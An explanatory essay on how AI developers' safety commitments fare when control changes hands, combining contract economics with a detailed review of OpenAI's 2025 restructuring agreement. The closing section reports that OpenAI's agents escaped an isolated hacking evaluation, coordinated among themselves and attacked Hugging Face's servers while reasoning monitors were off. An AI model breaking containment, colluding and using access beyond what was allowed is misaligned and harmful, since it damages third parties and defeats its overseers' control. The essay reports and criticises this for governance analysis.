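# Keeping AI developers to their safety duties after models, assets or control change hands

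## Why safety promises weaken when control changes hands

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, forbid certain uses, and hold back or withdraw models that prove unsafe. Some of these promises are published policies, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. Others carry more legal weight because they are part of a contract, a corporate charter (the document that sets out a company's purpose and the powers of those who run it), a settlement with a regulator, or a statute. A safety duty is an obligation of any of these kinds to act, or refrain from acting, in order to reduce harm from an AI system.

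AI developers and the things they make can change hands in several ways. Founders sell shares to investors. Companies reorganise, list on a stock exchange or sell themselves to a larger firm. They license their models to customers or publish them for anyone to download, and their researchers leave for rivals. After any of these events, someone new may decide what happens to a model, an asset or the whole company. This is a transfer of control, and the new decision-maker may not have made any safety promises.

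AI companies have tried to prepare for this. The law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote in ProMarket in 2024 that the leading labs had all adopted unusual structures to protect a social purpose from the pursuit of profit. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control, Anthropic gave a trust the right to appoint directors, and DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 came with a condition about an independent ethics board. Tallarita doubted that shielding a board from investors would be enough, because the board itself may stray, and someone must then have both the power and a reason to stop it. Economists have studied the same problem for decades, using printers, prisons and airlines as examples, and their theory explains much about which promises outlast the people who made them.

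### What changes hands

A transfer of capabilities lets someone else use a model but leaves the developer unchanged. Under an ordinary licence, the customer reaches the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. If the developer instead releases an open-weight model, by publishing its trained parameters, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. In both cases the developer's promises about its own conduct still apply, but it is unclear whether the limits on use apply to whoever now runs the model.

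A transfer of assets takes technology, data, computing equipment or people out of the company. The company doesn't own its people, but their knowledge may be most of what a buyer wants. The old company can survive with its charter and contracts intact but very little left for them to govern. Whether the recipient is also responsible for the old company's obligations depends on the rules of successor liability, which the deal between Character.AI and Google tests.

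Control of a company can change through a restructuring, a stock-market listing or a takeover. The models, staff and contracts may all stay where they were, and the company remains the same legal person, so every written duty still applies to it. Although this seems the safest kind of transfer for a safety duty, economic theory gives reasons to worry about it more than about the others, because much of what a company promises is unwritten.

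Actual deals mix these forms. A large firm can hire a start-up's researchers and take a licence to its model without buying any shares.

### What a duty needs in order to survive

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking a promise impossible or costly later. A deposit that the promisor forfeits on breach is one, and so is a charter clause that the company cannot change without an outsider's consent. An announcement is not one, however sincere, because the person who made it can withdraw it for free. To bind a new owner or user, a safety duty needs four things:

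- A verifiable trigger, meaning a condition that a court or another outsider can establish has occurred. "We will stop if the model becomes too dangerous" fails, since people can argue about it forever. "We will stop if the model passes this test, run by this laboratory" might succeed.
- An enforcer: a person or body with the legal right to act on a breach and a reason to do it.
- A cost of breach that exceeds what the breach is worth.
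- A link to the new holder. A contract binds the people who signed it, and as a rule a later buyer of the asset did not. The link can come from a fresh signature, from a charter that travels with the company, or from a statute that applies to whoever operates the model.

Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another. Even a ruinous fine will not deter a breach that no outsider can prove, and a clear duty does little if the only person entitled to sue now works for the buyer. Items on the list can also conflict, because the conditions a court can check most easily tend to be narrow, and a determined owner can get around a narrow condition.

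An enforcer is probably the hardest thing to supply. Tallarita drew this lesson from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Musk had little public information about the company's inner workings and had to guess at the rest. He was also trying to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can do that, and their offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits closely. Tallarita proposes giving outsiders enforceable powers and strong incentives to use them, but concedes that the design problem may have no solution.

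### Contracts with gaps

A buyer who signs a written safety duty still gets, as the asset's new owner, every right the contract doesn't list. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) calls these residual rights, to distinguish them from the specific rights that the contract lists.

Their simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract doesn't cover, so whoever owns the printing press decides. That power comes with ownership, without the printer having bargained for it, because the parties could not have foreseen every situation or it would have cost too much to list them all.

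Grossman and Hart built this into a model with two dates. At the first date, two firms sign a contract, and their managers then make investments that are valuable only within the relationship. The later production decisions are too complicated to describe in advance, so the contract can specify only who owns what. By the second date, the uncertainty is resolved and the firms can bargain over those decisions. If they fail to agree, each owner uses its own assets as it chooses. Ownership therefore determines what each side gets without an agreement, and through that, how the gains are divided and how much each manager is willing to invest beforehand.

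Safety work at an AI company involves many decisions that a contract cannot settle in advance. A contract of sale can require the buyer to test every new model before release, but it cannot fully specify what counts as a new model, which dangers to test for in three years' time, how long the testers get, or what to do about a worrying but ambiguous result. Tallarita similarly argues that no contract can specify whom to appoint to the board next or when to dismiss the chief executive. These decisions belong to whoever holds the residual control rights, the rights to decide what the contract leaves open, and after a takeover the buyer holds them.

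Grossman and Hart show why a buyer's promise to interfere with the safety team only for good business reasons is weak. An owner cannot commit to intervene selectively, because its residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand. The buyer can give up listed powers, but it cannot give up the unlisted ones without ceasing to be the owner in any useful sense.

In the model, the two firms can renegotiate freely at the second date, so they always reach the production decision that is best for them jointly. This is reassuring in the model's original setting but alarming here, because a safety duty mostly protects people who take no part in the negotiation. If a developer and its buyer would both be richer without the duty, free renegotiation lets them remove it.

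Four years later Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed ownership to one power, the right to exclude others from an asset, and asked how it affects employees. They imagined a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. For 100 the chef can learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper's permission to come aboard and the customer's agreement to pay. Splitting the 240 three ways would give the chef 80, less than the training costs, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining. The chef then gets half of the 240, or 120, so he takes the training.

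So employees put their effort where the owner of the assets will later reward it, even without being told to. A safety researcher is in much the same position as the chef, because the work needs unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, and the owner decides who has access to them. If a new owner cares less about that work, members of the safety team will start to drift towards projects that lead to access and promotion, even if nobody shuts the team down or breaches a duty. Hart and Moore did not test this inference from their economic model, but it suggests that a list of preserved job titles is poor evidence that a safety function has survived a sale.

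Hart and Moore also distinguish control from profit. A firm that only wants a share of another firm's profits can get it by contract, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants to decide how the assets are used. Whether a large investment in an AI developer transfers control therefore depends on the votes, vetoes and dependencies that come with the money.

*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that this line of theory assumes owners can perfectly enforce their residual rights. Where measuring and enforcing are costly, other people can capture part of an asset from its nominal owner. The objection seems right for AI models. The developer of an open-weight model may keep the copyright and many licence conditions, but it no longer has the practical power to exclude anyone.

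### Cutting what the contract cannot describe

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why new owners often have a reason to use the gap in the contract. Its example is a government deciding whether to run a prison itself or hand it to a private contractor. The manager can put effort *e* into reducing costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers the quality of the service by *b(e)*, for instance because the prison now hires cheaper guards. The crucial assumption is that the cut doesn't breach the contract, which is too vague to forbid it. The drop in quality is observable, because both sides can see it, but not verifiable, because neither can prove it to a court.

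Society as a whole would want the manager to maximise *c(e) − b(e) − e*, the saving less the damage less the effort. The best level of effort, *e\**, satisfies

*c′(e\*) − b′(e\*) = 1*,

where the primes denote the effect of one more unit of effort. A private owner keeps the saving and bears none of the damage, so it goes on cutting until

*c′(e) = 1*.

The owner no longer counts the damage, so they keep cutting past *e\** until the shrinking savings from another unit of effort no longer cover that effort. Suppose a unit of effort saves 1.2 and does 0.6 of damage. The owner still finds it worthwhile, but society gains only 0.6 after the damage, which is less than the one unit of effort spent.

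Under public ownership, the manager must get the government's approval for any cost cut, and the government cares about quality. The two therefore bargain over the saving minus the damage to quality. But the manager has less incentive to improve anything, because he has to share the gains from every innovation and may lose his job to someone cheaper. For this reason, Hart and colleagues do not conclude that the state should run everything. The useful lesson for AI is that when someone who bears the damage can veto cuts, the damage counts in the decision.

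Two of their assumptions make the problem milder in the prison example than it is for AI. They assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though they point out that cuts to guards' training could well violate this. Cuts to safety testing may typically do more harm than they save, in which case the right amount of cutting is none. They also assume that nobody runs out of money, a problem that the worked example below includes.

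### Buyers who never gave their word

A founder may keep every safety measure out of conviction, even when cutting some would be profitable. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) offers a theory of why companies want such people in charge and what happens when a buyer removes them.

Companies rely heavily on implicit contracts, which are promises that everyone understands but no court will enforce. Employees learn skills that are useless elsewhere because they expect a fair reward later. Suppliers buy specialised equipment because they expect the orders to continue. Shareholders profit from this trust, so they have reason to appoint managers who will keep their word and to make those managers hard to remove. Years later, some of the promises have become expensive, and shareholders would gain from breaking them, but the managers refuse. In a hostile takeover,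 which the target's managers oppose, the bidder replaces those managers. It owes nobody anything under the old promises, so it breaks them, and the shareholders of both companies share the gains.

This works only if the takeover comes as a surprise. Employees who see it coming will realise that a manager's trustworthiness does not protect them if the next owner can dismiss him, and they will not make the investment. The same reasoning applies to a safety promise long before any sale. A regulator or partner that gives an AI company some latitude because it trusts the founders gets little assurance in return if the founders can be gone in a month.

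Shleifer and Summers limit their claim to hostile takeovers and warn against extending it to friendly ones, which they treat as a separate phenomenon. It therefore does not cover a founder who willingly sells an AI company. They do suspect that friendly rescuers are not always so friendly, and cite Lawrence Tisch, who came to the aid of the broadcaster CBS and then dismissed hundreds of employees. The narrower point that the buyer did not make the company's unwritten promises still applies to an agreed sale. How many of those promises the buyer breaks then depends on what it has to gain.

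### Can reputation and the sale price do the work?

A reasonable objection is that a company that breaks its word will lose customers, staff and partners, so a sensible buyer will keep the promises that are worth keeping. And if their trust is valuable, a buyer who plans to preserve it should outbid one who plans to destroy it.

Shleifer and Summers describe the standard theory of unenforceable promises, which they credit to the economist David Kreps. Managers keep such a promise as long as the future trust they gain by keeping it is worth more than what they would gain by breaking it now. Shleifer and Summers add that people are often more honest than this requires. Travellers tip as generously as regular customers, and after the inflation of the late 1970s most American pension plans that promised a fixed benefit raised their payments, although no contract obliged them to. But this kind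 of decency depends on the particular people in charge, and a change of control replaces them. Grossman and Hart remark that a calculated concern for reputation should help to sustain promises both between separate firms and within a single firm, so they see no clear reason why it should affect who owns what.

Competition can strengthen a supplier's incentive to maintain quality. Hart and colleagues show that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives if customers buy the service directly, can judge its quality, and can choose between rivals at every level of quality, because any drop in quality then lowers the price the supplier can charge. Some AI safety works this way. For example, a business whose AI assistant leaks its files will notice and switch to another supplier.

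The argument fails when the victim is not a customer. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has no purchase to withdraw. The model's customers may not know about the break-in, and some may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Potential victims would also struggle to pay the owner to be careful. Shleifer and Summers consider a town that depends on the donations and business of an oil company whose new owner wants to leave. The residents might jointly be willing to pay it to stay, but each would rather let the neighbours pay, so the money never gets collected. The people an AI model might harm are more scattered than the residents of one town, and most of them don't know they are at risk.

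The sale price does no better, and may make matters worse. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, model a founder who is about to sell her company and can steer it towards a "clean" or a "dirty" course. The dirty course earns more and does damage *d* to outsiders. Buyers of the shares do not feel responsible for a decision they had no part in, so they pay full price for a dirty company. The market therefore values the company at its clean profit if it is clean and at its higher, dirty profit if it is dirty. The founder picks the clean course only if the weight λ that she gives to harm done to others (from 0 for none to 1 for full weight) satisfies

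*λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d*.

Unless something prevents it, an owner will sell to the highest bidder. A high bid can mean that the bidder runs companies well, but the price alone doesn't show where the gain comes from. Shleifer and Summers illustrate this with three imaginary takeovers that each raise the share price by 25 percent. In one, the dismissed workers find equally good jobs at once. In another, the gain comes mostly from wage cuts. In the last, whole towns lose their livelihood.

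Dispersed ownership adds to this pressure. A small shareholder who would prefer the company to stay clean knows that her few shares will not decide a takeover bid, so she sells to the dirty bidder along with everyone else. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and make the company dirty first. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift. Their related draft, *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), concludes that regard for shareholders' wider values may not be sustainable at all where nothing restrains takeovers.

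*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, accepts that AI companies drift from their commitments but does not blame ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that had already weakened those shareholders' power. The chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's employees and Microsoft, its investor and supplier, forced his return. One episode with many possible motives cannot establish the whole thesis, but it fits Hart and Moore's theory. The board had the formal right to decide, but the assets' value depended on employees who could leave, so control could shift without any shares being sold.

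Reputation still has some value. Harm to outsiders sometimes leads to lawsuits, regulation or public anger against the company, which gives the owner its own reason to prevent that harm. The strength of that reason will vary from case to case, and Hart and Zingales, who offer a theoretical model, do not measure it.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company spends $30 million a year on safety testing. Testing saves the company $10 million a year in accidents and lost customers, and it spares outsiders $100 million a year in harm. The founder cares about the mission, so having the tests done is worth another $25 million a year to her.

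| Whose interests count | Yearly benefit of testing | Yearly cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder's | 10 + 25 = 35 | 30 | Testing continues |
| Those of a buyer indifferent to the mission | 10 | 30 | Testing stops and the buyer gains 20 |
| The company's and outsiders' together | 10 + 100 = 110 | 30 | Testing is worth 80 more than it costs |

The founder only narrowly favors continuing the tests. In Hart and Zingales's terms, she gives the harm done to outsiders a weight of 0.25 (25/100), just above the threshold of 0.2 (20/100). If she had valued the mission at 15, she would have stopped the tests herself, even without a sale.

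Suppose she now sells the company. It earns 20 a year more without the testing, so a buyer who expects to be free of the duty can offer a correspondingly higher price. If she can bind the buyer to the duty, she will accept the lower price, because she gives up 20 to keep something she values at 25. If she can't, the buyer can offer the higher price along with a friendly assurance that the testing will continue, because the assurance doesn't bind him.

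Suppose the contract does impose the duty, and there is a 40 percent chance that anyone will detect and prove a breach. The buyer compares a certain gain of 20 from breaching with a 40 percent chance of paying a penalty. The penalty must reach 50 to deter the buyer, since 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the chance were only 10 percent, the penalty would have to reach 200. A verifiable trigger is worth having because it makes a breach easier to prove, which lowers the penalty needed to deter one.

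But the company may not have 50. If it has assets of only 30, it can pay only 30, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 30 = 12 and the buyer still gains 8. Raising the penalty on paper to 500 changes nothing. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages it may come to owe, so the threat of liability deters it too little. Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm, so even a rich company can be judgment-proof against a catastrophe. An owner can also create a judgment-proof company by placing the risky activity in a subsidiary with hardly any money. The penalty would deter the buyer again if the chance of detection rose to two-thirds, because 2/3 × 30 = 20, or if somebody had set the missing money aside in advance, as the operators of reactors and mines do with bonds.

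Even an enforcer who can stop a breach for certain may agree to waive the duty. Suppose the breach would be worth 20 to the buyer and would personally cost the enforcer 5. Any payment between 5 and 20 in return for a waiver then leaves both of them better off, and an even split of the gain would put it at 12.5. The outsiders lose 100 but have no part in the negotiation. The payment could be a bribe, but it could also be better terms in another contract or a concession on a matter the enforcer cares about more. If the enforcer can only sue the thinly funded company, with the same 40 percent chance of success, his price falls further. The buyer could breach and expect to pay 12, so the buyer will offer no more than that for a waiver.

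The bargain fails once the enforcer's own loss exceeds 20. An enforcer who bore even a quarter of the outsiders' harm would reject every offer the buyer could rationally make. A legal right to enforce is therefore not enough. Anyone judging such an arrangement should also ask what the enforcer would lose from a breach and who could compensate him for it.

### The public benefit corporation

Several AI developers have built their mission into their legal form. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public benefit named in its charter. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

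The public benefit corporation form gives directors who want to spend money on safety good protection against shareholder complaints, but it does much less to compel directors who don't want to. Delaware's statute protects a decision about how to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests if the decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue, even those the company's stated purpose is meant to benefit.

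Measured against the four requirements, a PBC has a good link to the new holder, because the purpose stays in the charter when the shares change hands. But the trigger is vague, and the enforcer is a shareholder, so the right to enforce passes to the buyer with the shares. A buyer of the whole company becomes the only one entitled to sue over the company's neglect of the public, and would be suing its own directors. The buyer can also vote to remove the purpose from the charter.

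Founders who want more than this have to add an enforcer whom a buyer of ordinary shares cannot replace. The options that Hart and Zingales discuss include protective charter provisions, classes of shares with unequal votes, and boards that choose their own successors, as a charitable foundation's do. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, in a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, object to the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic because self-appointed guardians can override the investors. They find only one earlier trial of such an arrangement, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when it belonged to Unilever, and report that the guardians there hurt the investors and set back their own mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI, but the case suggests that guardians whom nobody can remove may also make mistakes.

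## OpenAI's restructuring: safety conditions agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit holds special shares that let it choose the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured written commitments about this arrangement in October 2025, before allowing it to go ahead. Nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and California sued in November 2026.

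### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in return for a capped share of future profits and certain rights to OpenAI's technology. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, the $6.6 billion raised in a late 2024 funding round would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on investors' profits.

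OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company changed course in 2025 after both attorneys general prompted it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the revised plan, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the subsidiary's directors and holds about a quarter of its stock. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion at the time, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

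The restructuring did not formally give anyone new control of OpenAI, but it changed what people stand to gain from the nonprofit's decisions. Investors' profits are no longer capped, and the nonprofit grows richer as the company does. The restructuring also made OpenAI much easier to sell or list on a stock exchange.

### Why the attorneys general had leverage

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of two states. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including out-of-state charities. Either could have challenged a deal that stripped the nonprofit of its control or its fair share of the value. The two could have complicated the restructuring and perhaps halted it, according to The San Francisco Standard's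 *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

They used this position to raise safety as well as charity law. In September 2025, after news reports linked ChatGPT conversations to several deaths, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board to demand better safety measures. In the same letter, they reminded the board that the restructuring plan "is subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, answered that OpenAI was fully committed to addressing their concerns.

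OpenAI had reason to hurry because a long dispute could have left it owing $6.6 billion. This let the attorneys general ask for terms that a court would probably never have ordered, such as a rule about who chairs a safety committee. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had obtained protection for the charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

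The attorneys general lost much of that leverage once they agreed not to object. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, and a court would hesitate to unwind a structure on which investors had staked so much money. The attorneys general still had their general legal powers and whatever commitments OpenAI had put in writing.

### What OpenAI agreed to

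California's terms fill 28 paragraphs of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. The next day, Delaware attached largely matching conditions to its Statement of No Objection. The PBC's certificate of incorporation, which is its legal charter, is separate from the "OpenAI Charter," a statement of principles on the company's website.

Paragraphs 2 and 7 establish the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit holds the Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointing directors, so other shareholders may also have some power to remove them. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC also needs its written approval for six kinds of action, including changing the mission in the certificate, selling the company or its material assets, and creating most kinds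 of new stock with a vote on directors.

Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. This is much stricter than the rule for an ordinary PBC, whose directors balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. The requirement is part of the PBC's certificate.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 deal with the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter. The chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can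 also require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

Other paragraphs are meant to give the nonprofit some independence. The PBC must supply it with staff, technology and other resources for free, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides (13). Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's (14).

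The attorney general's own rights are mostly to information. He can meet senior people from the PBC every quarter (18). The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission in the certificate, a material reduction of the Class N rights, or a move out of California (19). Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (24), and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing (27).

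### Gaps in the text

If the nonprofit decides to sell control of OpenAI, the attorney general has 21 days to study the deal after being notified, but he has no veto. To stop the sale, he must find a ground in general charity law. Paragraph 20 helps him somewhat by letting him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and by starting the 21 days only once he has all the material facts. A determined attorney general could use these powers to turn the notice period into a serious review, much like the one that produced the memorandum.

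Fewer events require advance notice to the attorney general than require the nonprofit's approval. A sale of material assets requires approval, but paragraph 19 doesn't require notice unless the sale also amounts to a change of control. OpenAI could therefore sell an important part of its technology with the nonprofit's approval and without warning the attorney general. A deal in which a rival licenses the models and hires the researchers might not count as a sale.

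The nonprofit keeps its control of the PBC and its approval rights only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and paragraph 2 allows its board to give up those shares. The memorandum does not tie the safety duties to the shares, but without the shares the nonprofit could no longer choose the PBC directors who must carry out those duties. Giving up the shares would very likely count as consenting to a change of control, and so require notice. The nonprofit's directors would still owe a duty to the mission, and the attorney general could accuse them of breaching it.

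It also does not define "safety and security", although the directors' special duty and the committee's approval right both depend on that phrase. The contract that creates the approval right may contain a definition, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Paragraph 9 entitles the attorney general to a copy, so the enforcer should know what it contains.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. Many of its paragraphs describe what the PBC will do, but the PBC did not sign it, so the attorney general would have to rely on the nonprofit to make the PBC comply. This works while the nonprofit controls the PBC. A buyer of the PBC would not be a party to the memorandum, which has no general clause binding successors. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach, so the attorney general would have to persuade the court to order compliance.

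The termination rule stops OpenAI from ending the agreement on its own, but it still allows the kind of bargain in the worked example above, in which an enforcer trades a safety duty for something he values more. California had other interests at stake. The memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs, offices and tax revenue, and its first commitment concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters. A later attorney general might relax a safety term to keep the company in the state, and the people the term protects would have no say.

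### Which duties would survive a new owner

Some of these duties are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which stays with the company after a sale, so they would bind the PBC even without the memorandum. Others depend on a contract, a board resolution or the memorandum alone.

| Duty | Where it is written | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints the directors (2) | Certificate, as a right of the Class N shares | The nonprofit's consent, after 21 days' notice |
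| PBC pursues the nonprofit's mission (3) | Certificate, Article III | The nonprofit's written approval, after 21 days' notice |
| Directors decide safety issues on the mission alone (8) | Certificate | An amendment, with no approval or notice specific to this clause |
| Committee approves the PBC's safety actions (9) | Contract between PBC and nonprofit | Agreement of both, with prompt disclosure to the attorney general |
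| Committee can halt releases (11) | The committee's mandate from the nonprofit's board | A decision of that board, after advance notice |
| Extra nonprofit-only director, public reports, regular meetings (14, 17, 18) | Memorandum | The attorney general's written consent |

The third row contains a possible weakness. Paragraph 7 protects Article III of the certificate by name, along with the rights of the Class N shares. If the clause on safety decisions is in another article, amending it might not require the nonprofit's written approval as a shareholder or notice to the attorney general. The PBC's directors would still have to propose the change, and the nonprofit appoints them, so the weakness matters little unless both boards want the change.

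A duty in the certificate also needs someone to enforce it. Inside the company, that is chiefly the nonprofit, because the other shareholders would often gain from a breach. If the nonprofit sold its control, the clause might stay unchanged but have no one left who wanted to enforce it.

The wording of the mission also matters, because paragraph 8 makes the mission the only thing directors may consider. The memorandum fixes the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate, which according to the Delaware Department of Justice includes the safe development and distribution of AGI. OpenAI used to state in its tax filings that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and The Conversation found that the filing for 2024 omitted "safely". Some critics treat this as a change to the mission, but the tax filing doesn't alter the mission fixed by the memorandum. A larger problem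 is that the mission can justify speed as well as caution. A director could sincerely argue for an early release because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, and it would be hard to prove that money had influenced him.

### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's mission that Elon Musk, an early backer, brought against the company. The case went to trial in a federal court in California, and the testimony appears in the transcript for May 12, 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring and now tracks OpenAI's compliance with it, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The trial did not undo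 the restructuring, and the nonprofit still held its Class N shares in September.

Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a press release because he was under oath and delaying a model is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. But he was describing his own committee, and the quoted passage includes no model names or dates. The committee has had its present mandate since September 2024, so one or both delays may predate the memorandum. Notably, the public learned of the delays through a competitor's private lawsuit. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but sets no date, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not published one.

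The two boards overlap almost completely. For most of the year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and the two directors whom OpenAI added in July 2026 joined both boards. On September 9, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The requirement's wording is open to some argument, because paragraph 14 refers to a "current" nonprofit director and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition.

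Christiano's appointment adds relevant expertise but does not change the majority. When the PBC asks the nonprofit for approval, nine people are in effect asking themselves, with different duties depending on which board is meeting. The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the decision. In the earlier worked example, a buyer had to pay the enforcer to waive a duty. Here the enforcer owns about a quarter of the company, so it gains from a profitable breach without any such payment.

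Some overlap makes sense because directors who sit on the PBC's board know what the company is doing, while a board of outsiders might depend entirely on what the company chose to tell them. That makes independent staff more important, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the PBC, even though it has hired people to give away money. When asked at the trial about staff for safety research, Taylor replied that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit's board could insist on getting the staff under paragraph 13, so it is partly responsible if the committee lacks help.

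The coalition also graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and left three open. These are opponents' judgments, but the number of presumptions shows that even lawyers who study the agreement closely cannot tell from outside whether OpenAI is keeping much of it.

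### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

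- From May 12, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board.
- On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later.
- The agents then found another way out. About 700 of some 1,200 took part in a weekend-long attack, in which they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
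- OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and disclosed its part on July 21.

The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it showed what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the company promised tighter controls, more isolated test environments and much more spending on ways to intervene quickly. OpenAI also published a technical report, let outside researchers investigate, and assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee the company's own inquiry. On November 16 it began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from within the company, a programme it describes in *Our first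 phase of embedded assessments*. The company maintains that every major laboratory has had the same problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, which gives the claim some support.

OpenAI's critics reply that the attack was foreseeable, because staff carried on after seeing weeks of warning signs. On the known timeline, that seems a fair criticism of OpenAI's management. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its agreement with the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain argues that the agreement covers the kind of choices the staff made, and rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of the rule that safety decisions must rest on the mission alone. But paragraph 8 binds directors and committee members, so its wording does not cover an engineer who resumes a test too early, even to meet a commercial deadline, unless the directors were involved.

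The committee's approval right raises a similar difficulty. On any ordinary reading, restarting a dangerous evaluation is an action relating to safety and security. If the contract covers such actions, a few part-time directors must approve a stream of engineering decisions, which they could hardly do without staff. If it covers only large decisions such as releases, it excludes the choices that led to OpenAI's most serious known incident. The contract is secret, so the public can't tell which decisions it covers. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

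Kolter's two delays are therefore consistent with the Hugging Face attack. A release is visible and has a date, so a committee can insist on reviewing it beforehand. The attack involved an unreleased model in a test that nobody outside the company could see. The committee's mandate covers model development, so it could have demanded safer testing, but it first had to learn that something was wrong.

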